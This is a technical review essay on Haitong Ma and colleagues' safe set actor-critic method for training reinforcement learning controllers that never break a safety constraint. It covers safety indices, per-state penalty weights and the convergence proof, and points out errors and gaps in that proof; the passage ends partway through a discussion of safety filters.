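# Haitong Ma's work on zero-constraint-violation policies in model-free constrained reinforcement learning

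## The problem the paper addresses and where it came from

Safe set actor-critic (SSAC) is an algorithm for training a controller, such as the software that steers a robot or a car, to do its task without breaking a safety rule, for example a minimum distance to obstacles. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. SSAC aims to produce a finished controller that never breaks the rule, whereas many earlier methods allowed rare violations. Haitong Ma, Changliu Liu, Shengbo Eben Li, Sifa Zheng, Wenchao Sun and Jianyu Chen proposed it in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint of 25 November 2021. The journal version, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Safe Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, went online in January 2024 and appeared in *IEEE Transactions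 on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, volume 36, issue 2, in 2025.

At the time of the preprint, Ma was a master's student in an intelligent-driving laboratory at Tsinghua University, advised by Li and Zheng. In the summer of 2021 Ma also worked remotely with Changliu Liu, who leads the Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Liu was pursuing the same goal with other coauthors. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) reported zero safety violations on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, while keeping 95% ± 9% of the reward that comparison methods earned. Ma finished the master's degree in 2022 and went to Harvard for a doctorate with Na Li. On a homepage from around that time, Ma said much of the research was about "learning zero-violation safe policy using constrained reinforcement learning".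 On GitHub, Ma later described the focus of the earlier work as "provable learning-based safety guarantees".

### Constrained Markov decision processes

At each step, a controller of this kind reads the state s (such as a car's speed and its distance to the next obstacle), picks an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. The world then moves to a next state s'. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process. The policy, π, is the rule that picks the actions, and in SSAC it is a neural network. SSAC is model-free, which means it learns from sampled transitions, without equations or a learned simulator of how the system moves.

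Safety enters through a second number, the cost c. In the usual benchmarks the cost is 1 at a time step when the controller breaks a safety rule and 0 at every other step. Adding a limit on it gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, an earlier paper from the same Tsinghua group, write the problem as:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  C(π) = E[ Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

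The E stands for an average over all the runs the policy might produce, from every possible starting state. The discount factors γ and γ_c lie between 0 and 1 and make later steps count for less. The limit d is the amount of discounted cost the designer will tolerate. If one step in ten is dangerous, spread evenly, and γ_c is 0.99, the discounted cost is about 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so a limit of d = 10 allows a controller to break the rule a tenth of the time.

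### A penalty that comes after the harm

Ma and coauthors see the cost signal as an obstacle to setting the cost limit d to zero. The cost stays at 0 while a car approaches a wall and jumps to 1 on contact, so the learner is penalized only after the collision. They call this a "posterior penalty".

*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy* describes a paradox in existing methods. The learner can estimate which actions are dangerous only from samples in which the cost was 1, and a policy that stopped having accidents would stop producing such samples. The estimate of danger would then fade, and further learning, which pulls towards reward, would lead the policy back to the dangerous region. The authors conclude that these methods cannot learn a zero-violation policy even after convergence, when training has settled.

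The first step of this argument is hard to dispute. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had already pointed out in *Trial without Error* that a model-free learner with no prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Training from a 0/1 cost alone therefore cannot be accident-free, but it does not follow that accidents must continue forever.

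That requires the learner to forget, and there is experimental evidence that it does, though from older and simpler systems. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A separate component blocked each such move and gave the agent a large penalty for attempting it. Long after the agent had mastered the game, it still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode. The probability that its network gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate of attempts fell to 0.003 per episode, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, it fell to zero. Always taking the most probable action did not help while learning was on (the rate was 0.079), so the cause was forgetting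 and not just random action choice.

Many algorithms, including SSAC, keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they draw training samples, so they can keep learning from an old accident for a while after the policy has changed. The buffer in *Feasible Actor-Critic* holds 500,000 transitions, or 500 episodes of the full 1,000 steps. If new transitions replace the oldest, the record of a last crash is gone after 500 clean episodes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe this failure in deep Q-networks, a standard family of game-playing learners, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They add that an unlimited buffer only postpones the failure, because if the learner samples evenly from all past transitions, accidents become a vanishing share of the data.

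To prevent forgetting, Lipton and colleagues kept a separate buffer of states that had come shortly before a catastrophe. They trained a second network to predict danger, taking half of its samples from that buffer however rare accidents had become, and used its predictions as a penalty. On toy problems, the resulting agents learned from after-the-fact labels to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also note that a learner with a separate table entry for every state never forgets, because learning about one state doesn't change the entries for the others. So "cannot" is too strong as a general claim. The paradox holds for a learner that uses a neural network, keeps updating it, and has no protected store of past accidents. It applies most strongly to methods that discard their samples after each update, as the Pong agent did. Another way to avoid the paradox is to stop training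 at a good moment, provided someone can tell when that is.

Ordinary constrained methods also fail to reach zero for a second reason, unrelated to forgetting. Many of them multiply the cost by a penalty weight, which they raise when the average cost is above the limit d and lower when it is below. If d is positive and the policy is safer than required, the weight falls until the policy drifts back to the limit. Setting d = 0 removes this effect, because a 0/1 cost can't average less than zero and so the weight is never lowered. The estimate of danger still fades, and that is the problem the paper addresses.

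Even a perfect memory covers only the dangers that the learner has already met, plus whatever the network generalises from them, and accidents have to happen to fill it. This seems to be the better argument for SSAC's approach, which replaces the 0/1 cost with a graded measure of danger. The plain version, φ0, is the minimum safe distance minus the actual distance. It changes at every step, so a near miss provides information that a 0/1 cost discards. SSAC trains on a hand-designed extension of φ0 called the safety index.

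SSAC therefore changes the problem as well as the algorithm, because a designer has to provide the measure. Distances are easy to get in a simulator and on some robots, but they may be harder to get elsewhere. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) treats a continuous violation function as often unavailable in practical applications. It addresses learning from a fixed dataset that contains no unsafe samples. As in SSAC, knowledge of danger comes from information the designer supplies in advance, here a description of the constraint, rather than from accidents.

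### Three meanings of "zero violation"

The phrase "zero constraint violation" has several meanings in this literature, and a result under one of them says little about the others.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, define zero violation in terms of averages. Their algorithm works with finite sets of states and actions and needs a generative model, which returns a sampled next state for any chosen state and action. Earlier algorithms typically came within a small error ε of the best possible reward and overshot the constraint by a similar amount. Bai and colleagues tightened the constraint slightly so that the error stays within the added margin and the original limit still holds. They proved that on the order of 1/ε² samples suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε⁵ for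 the best earlier method without overshoot. But their constraint signal runs from −1 to 1 and only its discounted average has to meet the limit, so good steps can offset bad ones, and a policy with zero violation in this sense can still do something dangerous in every run.

SSAC claims that its trained policy never breaks the rule at any time step. A CMDP can also express this requirement by setting the cost limit d to 0. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that when costs are never negative, their expected sum can be zero only if unsafe events have probability zero. The tightening trick cannot work at this limit, because no policy can have a cost below zero. Four years after the SSAC preprint, *SB-TRPO* still describes the zero-cost problem as significantly under-explored in model-free safe reinforcement learning.

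Ma and coauthors state that SSAC does not guarantee zero violation during training, and it does violate the constraint early on. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* does offer such a guarantee, but the learner must know a strictly safe policy before it starts. It can then avoid all violation with a probability as close to 1 as desired, though the total reward it gives up over K episodes grows roughly as the square root of K. This guarantee, too, applies to expected cost, not to single steps. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows violations in a first phase and then runs only safe policies. The total violation therefore stays below a constant however long training lasts, and the final policy has none.

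*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records whether each algorithm's safety guarantee holds during training or only after convergence, and it lists the algorithm of Bai and coauthors as safe only after convergence. SSAC also claims safety only after convergence, but its safety requirement is much stricter.

### Averages and single states

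*Feasible Actor-Critic* had already raised the objection to averages. A limit on expected cost allows some starting states to be unsafe as long as others make up for them, and it doesn't show which ones are unsafe. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v from distance D and can slow down by at most 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop, so it can avoid a collision exactly when D is at least that long. The team trained a policy under an average constraint, using only starting states from which the car could stop in time, and then tested it from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed. The starts from which the policy avoided a collision poorly matched those from which a collision was avoidable.

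The same paper has figures from two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot collects rewards among obstacles. The limit was 10% dangerous steps, and a test episode counted as dangerous if it exceeded that limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and the Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, constrain the average, while feasible actor-critic constrains each starting state separately.

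| Method | Point-Button: average dangerous steps | Point-Button: dangerous episodes in 100 | Car-Goal: average dangerous steps | Car-Goal: dangerous episodes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 13.2% | 73 | 16.7% | 77 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10.5% | 52 | 12.3% | 69 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11.1% | 66 | 9.8% | 47 |
| Feasible actor-critic | 6.4% | 3 | 6.1% | 8 |

The clearest case is PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal, which met the limit on average but exceeded it in nearly half of its test episodes. Feasible actor-critic exceeded the limit in far fewer episodes, but its return on Car-Goal was 7.5, compared with 11.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 18.6 for CPO. Wachi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in general terms, in which stricter constraints usually reduce reward.

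A statewise constraint is a safety requirement that must hold in every state, not only on average over many runs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* enforces such a constraint only partly. It requires the expected discounted cost to be at most d from each starting state for which some policy can achieve this, and it uses a multiplier network to learn a separate penalty weight for each state. But costs within a run still count against a budget, so under the 10% limit an episode of 1,000 steps could contain 100 violations and count as safe. SSAC replaces the budget with a condition on every action.

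Such a condition must distinguish recoverable states from unrecoverable ones before a collision, and distance alone is not enough to do this. In the braking example, a car 10 metres from the obstacle can stop in time at 9 m/s, because it needs only 8.1 metres. At 11 m/s it needs 12.1 metres and will crash whatever the policy does. φ0 depends only on distance, so it gives the same score in both cases.

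## The safety index and when it keeps a system safe

A car's controller usually chooses an acceleration, which takes time to affect distance. A car at 10 m/s covers a metre in a tenth of a second, and full braking at 5 m/s² shortens that by only 2.5 centimetres. If a rule forbade φ0 to rise, a car that is close and still approaching would therefore have no permitted action. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) show this for a simulated robot in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the expanded version of their earlier conference paper. In one unsafe state, they mapped the effect of the full range of drive and steering commands, and none lowered an index based on distance alone.

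Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka had proposed a remedy in 2014. They add to φ0 its rate of change, and further derivatives if necessary, until the score contains a quantity that the action changes directly:

φ = φ0 + k₁φ0′ + … + kₙφ0⁽ⁿ⁾

For a robot that controls its acceleration, the index needs only the first derivative of the distance. It becomes φ = d_min − d − k·ḋ, where ḋ is the rate at which the distance d changes (negative during an approach). The index stays at or below zero as long as the closing speed is at most (d − d_min)/k, so the permitted speed shrinks with the gap and reaches zero at the minimum distance. In the braking example above, with d_min = 0 and k = 1, the index at 10 metres is −1 for the car that can still stop and +1 for the car that cannot.

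SSAC uses a modified form that Zhao, He and Liu introduced:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ

Here σ adds a safety margin, n changes how steeply the score varies with distance, and k weights the approach speed. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports n = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.04. With these values and a minimum distance of 0.3 metres, a stationary robot scores zero at 0.36 metres.

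### Which actions the index allows

The control safe set contains the actions that, in a given state s, lead to a next state s' with

φ(s') ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}

φ has to stay at or below zero if it is already there, and it has to fall by at least η if it is well above zero. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives the safety index transition, which SSAC trains a network to predict. An action is allowed when the transition is at most zero.

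Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, the minimum distance is 0.3 metres, and the gap closes at 0.3 m/s. The plain measure φ0 is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the robot is not breaking the rule. But φ is 0.04 + 0.09 − 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.18, which is positive. The paper sets η to 0, so φ may not rise above 0.18 in the next step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, coasting and braking compare as follows:

| Action | Next distance | Next closing speed | Next φ | Safety index transition |
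|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.470 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.209 | +0.03 (forbidden) |
| Brake | 0.475 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.104 | −0.08 (allowed) |

The constraint thus rules out coasting while the robot is still 20 centimetres outside the forbidden zone.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

Under Proposition 1 of the SSAC paper, a policy never breaks the safety rule if it satisfies this condition in every possible starting state, the index is feasible, and the robot starts with both φ and φ0 at or below zero. The index is feasible if the control safe set contains at least one action in every relevant state. The proposition relies on forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside a given set of states never leaves it.

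The first half of the argument follows immediately, because an allowed action can't take φ from below zero to above it. That alone doesn't keep the robot far enough away, since φ can be negative when the robot is too close. For example, a robot 0.2 metres from the obstacle and retreating at 0.5 m/s has a φ of −0.41. The second half concerns a robot exactly at the minimum distance. If φ is at or below zero there, k·ḋ must be at least σ, so the distance is growing and the robot can't be crossing the minimum distance towards the obstacle.

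The guarantee holds only if the policy obeys the constraint everywhere, which a trained network does only approximately. The constraint also covers only possible starting states, so these have to include every state the robot visits later.

The proposition does not cover the robot in the worked example, because its φ is positive. With η = 0, the robot could brake just enough to hold φ at 0.18, and each action would be allowed because its transition is exactly zero. The closing speed would fall from 0.30 to 0.14 m/s, but after about one second the robot would cross the minimum distance, still moving forward. A positive η would force φ down at every step, though a small one might not lower it fast enough to prevent the violation.

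The text of the SSAC paper requires η > 0 and says that a robot starting outside the safe set will converge into it, but the paper's parameter table lists η = 0. Zhao and colleagues state in the expanded paper that a rule with η = 0 cannot bring an unsafe system back to safety. More exactly, the constraint no longer requires the system to return, though a policy may still return for other reasons. For robots that start inside the safe set, η = 0 is harmless in principle. Zhao and colleagues also used η = 0 in their violation-free Safety Gym runs, where a safety filter corrected the actions.

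### Choosing the parameters

Liu and Tomizuka proved that a suitable action always exists if the control has no limits. Real brakes have limits, so feasibility depends on σ, n and k. The hardest case is a robot heading straight for an obstacle at its top relative speed v_max while braking as hard as it can, with acceleration a_min (a negative number). The shrinking distance pushes φ up at a rate of n·dⁿ⁻¹·v_max, and the braking pulls it down at a rate of −k·a_min. For n above 1 the upward push is strongest far from the obstacle, so the largest distance at which φ can still be zero decides the matter. There dⁿ = σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max. Inserting this gives the design rule from the conference paper by Zhao and colleagues:

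n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ −a_min / v_max

The proof sets η to 0 and assumes a time step close to zero. It also assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any moment, and that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits.

The SSAC paper says that its Safety Gym parameters satisfy this rule. Its second task, turning left at a simulated intersection, looks more doubtful. Braking there is limited to 3 m/s², and with the reported parameters the rule becomes

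2·√(0.04 + d_min² + v_max) ≤ 3 / v_max

This condition fails at relative speeds above roughly 1.3 m/s, which is walking pace, even with a minimum distance of zero. At 10 m/s, the left side is at least 6.3 and the right side is 0.3. The calculation assumes that the index uses metres and seconds and that the same parameters apply to both tasks.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so an index that fails it may still be safe, and a car may never meet the worst case that the rule covers. Comparing stopping distances is a more direct check. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v reaches φ = 0 at a distance of √(0.04 + d_min² + v) and needs v²/6 metres to stop. With d_min = 0, it has room to stop only at speeds up to about 3.3 m/s, and a larger d_min lowers that limit. At higher speeds, the index scores some states as safe from which braking alone cannot prevent a violation,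 although steering might. If these parameters were used for driving, Proposition 1 does not explain the driving results, and the case for safety there rests on the simulations.

The assumption of a single critical obstacle also fits an intersection poorly. The driving task imposes four distance constraints for each surrounding vehicle, and an action that lowers the index for one vehicle can raise it for another.

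Better parameters are easy to calculate. With n = 1, the rule reduces to k ≥ v_max/(−a_min), so k = 3.3 is enough when v_max is 10 m/s. With n = 2, k would have to be about 445. But a feasible index can be very restrictive. With n = 1 and k = 3.3, a car may travel at 10 m/s only if its distance exceeds the minimum by more than 33 metres, twice the 16.7 metres it needs to stop. In one Safety Gym task, Zhao and colleagues found that a larger k made more actions safe but lowered the average return. They recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state.

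The expanded paper, whose journal version appeared in 2025, also drops the assumption of a near-zero time step. In a toy simulation with steps of 0.01 seconds, a controller that used the continuous-time condition let the index jump to a large positive value about halfway through the run. With the discrete-time condition, the index fell steadily until it was below zero. The revised design rule fixes n at 1 and has two parts:

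σ > the largest distance the robot can lose in one step

(η₀/dt + v_max) / k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}

Here dt is the time step, a_max is the maximum forward acceleration, and η₀ is a positive constant. The required decrease is η = η₀·|cos α|, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. Because η is zero when the robot circles an obstacle at a constant distance, another procedure pushes the robot out of that orbit. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with these additions, a robot starting in an unsafe state returns to the safe set in finite time.

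SSAC's index has n = 2, so the revised rule does not apply to it directly, but the requirement on σ still gives a rough idea of the speeds a margin can cover. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a margin of 0.04 metres covers closing speeds of up to 0.4 m/s.

### What the designer has to know

Although SSAC is model-free, the designer still needs to know a good deal about the system. Choosing the form of φ requires knowing that the action affects distance through acceleration, and checking the design rule requires the top relative speed and the braking limit. The robot must also be able to compute d and ḋ from its observations. In Safety Gym these come from simulated lidar and speed sensors, and in the driving task from the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles. The SSAC paper argues that needing these observations is no extra burden, because a controller without the speed of nearby cars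 should not be making decisions at all, which seems fair for collisions.

The analysis also assumes deterministic dynamics, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The paper calls this assumption common and reasonable in safe control. It is a strong assumption for an intersection with randomly generated traffic, where the next value of φ also depends on what other drivers do.

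### Tuning the index during training

In the same month as the SSAC preprint, *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed learning σ, n and k together with the policy. Its algorithm, FAC-SIS, keeps the formula for φ and adds a loss that averages the positive part of the safety index transition over the states visited. If even the best available policy cannot avoid raising φ in some states, the loss is positive, and the algorithm adjusts σ, n and k to reduce it.

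The adjustment uses the penalty weights from the multiplier network. In a state with no allowed action, the weight grows up to a cap. Ma and colleagues show that, once the policy and weights are optimal, the training objective equals the cap times the new loss, plus a constant. The policy, the multiplier network and the index can therefore all be trained on one objective, with the index changing most slowly. The loss tests only whether an allowed action exists. A very negative σ would pass this test because every state would be scored as safe, so the guarantee still depends on keeping σ positive.

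The team tested four indices on Safety Gym with five random seeds each:

- The plain measure φ0 had the worst safety record.
- A handcrafted index with n = 2 and σ = 0.3 failed to reach zero violations in the environments with obstacles of size 0.30.
- An index that Zhao, He and Liu had verified as feasible brought violations of the action constraint down to nearly zero.
- The learned index did the same, and its policy had no safety violations after training in any of the four environments shown.

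The handcrafted index's results raise concern about SSAC, whose index has the same form and exponent and a smaller margin. They show that adding approach speed isn't enough if the parameters are wrong. The learned index earned less reward than the other methods on tasks in which the robot travels to a goal, but comparable reward on tasks in which it pushes a box.

Ma and colleagues also compared the learned index with a numerical solution for a simple collision-avoidance problem. Training started from a handcrafted index, which classified some states as safe even though a collision was unavoidable. The learned index excluded those states, but it also excluded some from which the robot could have stayed safe. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the index's formula, which has too few parameters to match the true boundary.

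### Learning the feasible set

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the formula. Dongjie Yu and Ma contributed equally to this paper. Their method learns a safety value, the worst value that a plain danger measure h, such as φ0, will take from now on under the current policy:

V(s) = max{h(s), V(s')}

If V is at or below zero, the policy will never break the rule from that state. The largest feasible set contains every state from which some policy can achieve this. For the car approaching at 9 m/s from 10 metres, full braking leaves a gap of 1.9 metres, so the best possible V is −1.9. At 11 m/s, the best possible V is positive. Nobody has to choose k, because the learner learns from experience how well the car can brake.

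On a simple system with a known solution, the learned set closely matched the largest feasible set. A simulated quadrotor then had to stay between two heights while following a circle that extended beyond both. The reachability method stayed within the limits and otherwise tracked the circle closely. A version with a safety index flew above the upper limit and then moved horizontally. On Safety Gym, the safety-index version stayed around zero violations, while the reachability version had the best safety record.

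These comparisons favour reachability, but Yu and colleagues chose the safety index's parameters empirically, so the results show how a badly tuned index performs and are weaker evidence about a feasible one. The reachability method also causes more violations early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set. It is guaranteed to find the largest feasible set only if the starting states cover that set.

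*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises further objections. Outside the feasible set, the method minimises the worst future violation, which does not ensure that the system returns to the set even when it could. The training signal can also be weak, because an improvement that leaves the worst moment unchanged does not change V in the states before that moment. Like SSAC, the method assumes deterministic dynamics.

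Changliu Liu's group has since continued with both approaches. In *Safe Control of Quadruped in Varying Dynamics via Safety Index Adaptation* (2024), Yun, Chen and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that carried loads of up to 5.9 kg. A safety index computed for one load is no longer valid for another, and computing a new one from scratch can take several minutes. They instead adjusted the old index until the feasibility conditions held again, which took seconds. This keeps a formal guarantee, but it requires a model of the robot's motion and measurements of how each load changes that motion. SSAC was meant to work without these.

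Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *λ-Reachability* that such computations grow quickly with the number of state variables. They instead learn safety values for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. Earlier reachability methods update V from one step to the next, so the effect of a fall spreads back only one step per update. The new method takes the worst danger over a random number of future steps, which averages about 100 at the main setting before the length is capped. It then adds the network's estimate of what follows, with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. In simulation and on real robots, it located the boundary of the safe set and estimated the safety margin more accurately than one-step learning. However, it evaluates an existing policy, whereas SSAC and the method of Yu and colleagues use their safety measure to train one.

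## The learning algorithm and its convergence proof

SSAC builds its safety constraint into soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted future reward if the controller takes action a in state s. The policy learns to pick actions with a high Q and gets a bonus for keeping its choices partly random, which makes it explore. A parameter α sets the size of this bonus. SSAC adds two networks to soft actor-critic: Q_c(s, a), which predicts the safety index transition, and λ(s), which gives each state its own penalty weight.

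In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, training repeats four steps:

1. The controller takes an action. The algorithm computes the safety index transition, c, and stores it in the replay buffer with the states, the action and the reward.
2. The algorithm draws 256 stored transitions and adjusts Q_c to reduce the squared error ½(Q_c(s, a) − c)². It updates the reward critic as in ordinary soft actor-critic.
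3. At every third update, it adjusts the policy to reduce the average of α·log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λ(s)·Q_c(s, a).
4. At every twelfth update, it adjusts the multiplier network to increase the average of λ(s)·Q_c(s, a). The weight rises where Q_c is positive and falls where Q_c is negative.

In the earlier robot example, coasting has a transition of +0.03 and braking has one of −0.08. Suppose coasting brings 0.5 more in future reward. When λ is 1, the penalties differ by only about 0.1, so the policy coasts. Coasting's transition is positive, so λ rises. Once λ passes about 5, braking becomes the better choice and λ starts to fall. If the robot can brake with any force, the policy and λ can settle at the gentlest braking that keeps φ from rising.

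### What Q_c learns

The paper's definition of c (equation 11) contains a misprint. The first term in φ(s) − max{φ(s) − η, 0} should be φ(s'), as it is in the training loss (equation 12). With η = 0, the printed expression would never be positive and would not depend on the action, so the algorithm would never detect a violation.

The cost critic in *Feasible Actor-Critic* predicts all future cost. Its training target includes its own estimate for the next state, and the correct value changes whenever the policy changes. SSAC sets the cost discount factor to zero, so Q_c predicts only the cost of the immediate transition. Q_c can therefore be learned by ordinary regression on measured values, and samples collected by an old policy are as valid as new ones. SSAC can ignore later steps because φ already includes the approach speed.

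The designer fixes the safety index φ in advance, and Q_c learns only how actions change it, so it is misleading for Ma and coauthors to describe this in the SSAC paper as learning the safety index itself. If φ scores a state as safe when a violation is already unavoidable, even a perfect Q_c will reproduce the mistake.

Q_c's accuracy also depends on the samples collected near danger. Near misses supply some, but as the policy improves, the buffer will hold fewer fast approaches and bad actions, so Q_c has to extrapolate to them. The squared error is averaged over the buffer, so it can be small even when the error in a rare state is large.

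Regression causes a further problem when the outcome of an action is partly random, as in traffic, because Q_c learns the average transition. Suppose an action lowers φ by 0.1 nine times in ten and raises it by 0.5 otherwise. Its average transition is −0.04, so it would be allowed under Q_c. The multiplier update also averages over the policy's random choices, so some sampled actions may raise φ even when the average is at most zero.

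### A penalty weight for each state

A single penalty weight would constrain only the average transition, so safe states could offset dangerous ones. Constrained optimisation normally gives each constraint its own weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. With continuous states there are infinitely many constraints, so a table cannot hold all the weights. Ma and colleagues' *Feasible Actor-Critic* introduced a multiplier network that computes each weight from the state instead.

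The exact objective contains a sum over all states, which a learner cannot compute from samples. Ma and colleagues replaced the sum with an average over sampled states and proved that the optimal policy stays the same. The average weights each state's constraint by that state's probability, and multiplying by a positive weight does not change whether a quantity is at most zero. States with zero probability drop out, so the constraint applies only where the learner has data, which in the theory means the possible starting states. SSAC's implementation samples from the replay buffer instead, which probably helps because the buffer also holds states that the robot reaches later.

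*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, identifies the multiplier network as the difference between SSAC and standard Lagrangian methods. That network came from the earlier paper, so SSAC's own contribution is pairing it with the safety index transition.

The weights also indicate feasibility. A weight should be zero where the constraint is slack, positive where it is tight, and grow without limit where no policy can satisfy it. In their Safety Gym tests, Ma and colleagues treated any weight above 2 as infinite. In one episode, the weight passed 2 when moving blocks obstructed the robot, which turned and waited. The weight fell once the blocks had moved away and reached zero near the goal. Because all states share one network, a very large weight in an infeasible state could also raise the weights of similar states that are safe.

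Training a policy against changing weights can be unstable. The weight keeps rising until the violation stops, and by then it may be too large. The policy then becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the violations return. Ma and colleagues updated the multiplier network less often than the policy and started training it only when the cost was near its limit. They reported that this made training much more stable but still listed oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates as open problems. SSAC also uses delayed updates.

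### What Theorem 1 states

According to Theorem 1 of the SSAC paper, the parameters of the policy and the multiplier network converge with probability one to a locally optimal pair as the number of updates goes to infinity. No small change would improve a locally optimal policy, but a very different policy might be better. The theorem assumes that an allowed action always exists, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that the networks are smooth and have bounded parameters. The three-step proof also assumes that Q and Q_c have converged to their true values.

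The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the parameters can travel any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the sampling noise dies out. The noisy updates then follow the path of a smooth system that moves along the gradient. The policy must also learn much faster than the multiplier network, so that the penalty weights are almost constant while the policy adapts to them. For example, rates of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier network meet these conditions, where k is the number of updates.

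The convergence proof uses Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that can only fall as a system moves. For the policy, this quantity is the gap between the current objective and its value at a nearby minimum. The gap shrinks at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it stops shrinking only where the gradient is zero. The argument for the multiplier network is similar but has an extra error term, because the policy has not fully adapted. That term vanishes if the policy learns faster than the multiplier network.

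Training ends at a saddle point, where no small change to the policy lowers the objective and no small change to the multiplier network raises it. According to the proof, the constraint must then hold in every state. If Q_c were positive in some state, a larger multiplier there would raise the objective, which contradicts the assumption that the multiplier network is at a maximum.

### Slips and gaps in the proof

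Some of the errors are easy to correct. Equation 16 makes the policy's learning rate vanish relative to the multiplier's, but the paper's text and the Lyapunov argument both require the policy to learn faster. Ma and colleagues give the correct order in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, and swapping two symbols fixes the equation. The proof also gives the multiplier's equation of motion a minus sign, which would drive the multiplier away from its maximum. The algorithm has the right sign, and the argument works once the proof is changed to match.

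The learning rates in the experiments are a gap between the theorem and practice. Ma and coauthors present the delayed updates as a practical version of the two-timescale assumption. Dividing each reported rate by its update interval gives the effective speeds:

| | Policy | Multiplier network |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, start to end | 3×10⁻⁵ to 1×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶ |
| Updated every | 3 steps | 12 steps |
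| Rate per gradient step at the start | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 4.2×10⁻⁶ |
| Rate per gradient step at the end | 3.3×10⁻⁷ | 4.2×10⁻⁷ |

The theorem requires the ratio of the multiplier's learning rate to the policy's to shrink towards zero, but in these runs it grows from about 0.4 to 1.25. If both rates fall linearly over the same period, the policy's rate stays higher until roughly the last 1.5% of training, so the practical effect may be small. How fast each one actually changes also depends on the gradients and the optimiser. Still, the theorem doesn't cover these runs, so their convergence has to be judged empirically.

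The saddle-point step has a more serious gap. Its proof treats the nonzero gradient from one violating state as the gradient of the whole objective. But the whole gradient is an average over all states, which share the parameters of one network. Suppose a multiplier network has a single parameter that sets the same weight in two equally common states. If the transition is +0.1 in one state and −0.1 in the other, their contributions to the gradient cancel, and the multiplier stops changing although the policy still violates the constraint in the first state.

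This extreme case amounts to the single average constraint that the multiplier network was meant to replace. A network with two layers of 256 units can separate states much better, but the proof does not show that it separates them completely. The step would hold for a table with one entry per state. It would also hold if the network could adjust each state's weight independently, but the paper does not assume this.

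In *Joint Synthesis*, Ma and colleagues argue that errors in Q_c add only a fixed, bounded bias, which does not stop the policy from converging. But the bias can change which policy the algorithm converges to. If Q_c underestimates the rise in φ by 0.02 in some state, the final policy may choose an action there that raises φ by 0.02.

With its minor errors corrected, the proof gives better support for the claim that training converges than for the claim that the resulting policy satisfies the constraint everywhere.

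### Are safety filters only locally optimal?

Ma and coauthors present their theorem as an advantage over safety filters, which they say "only guarantee local optimality on the action space". A typical filter replaces a dangerous action with the nearest allowed one. If a robot is driving straight at a pillar, the nearest allowed action may be to brake, although steering around the pillar earlier would have earned more reward. This is a fair objection to adding a filter to an already trained policy.

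It is much weaker if the filter is active during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action is safe if it keeps the system within the largest feasible set.

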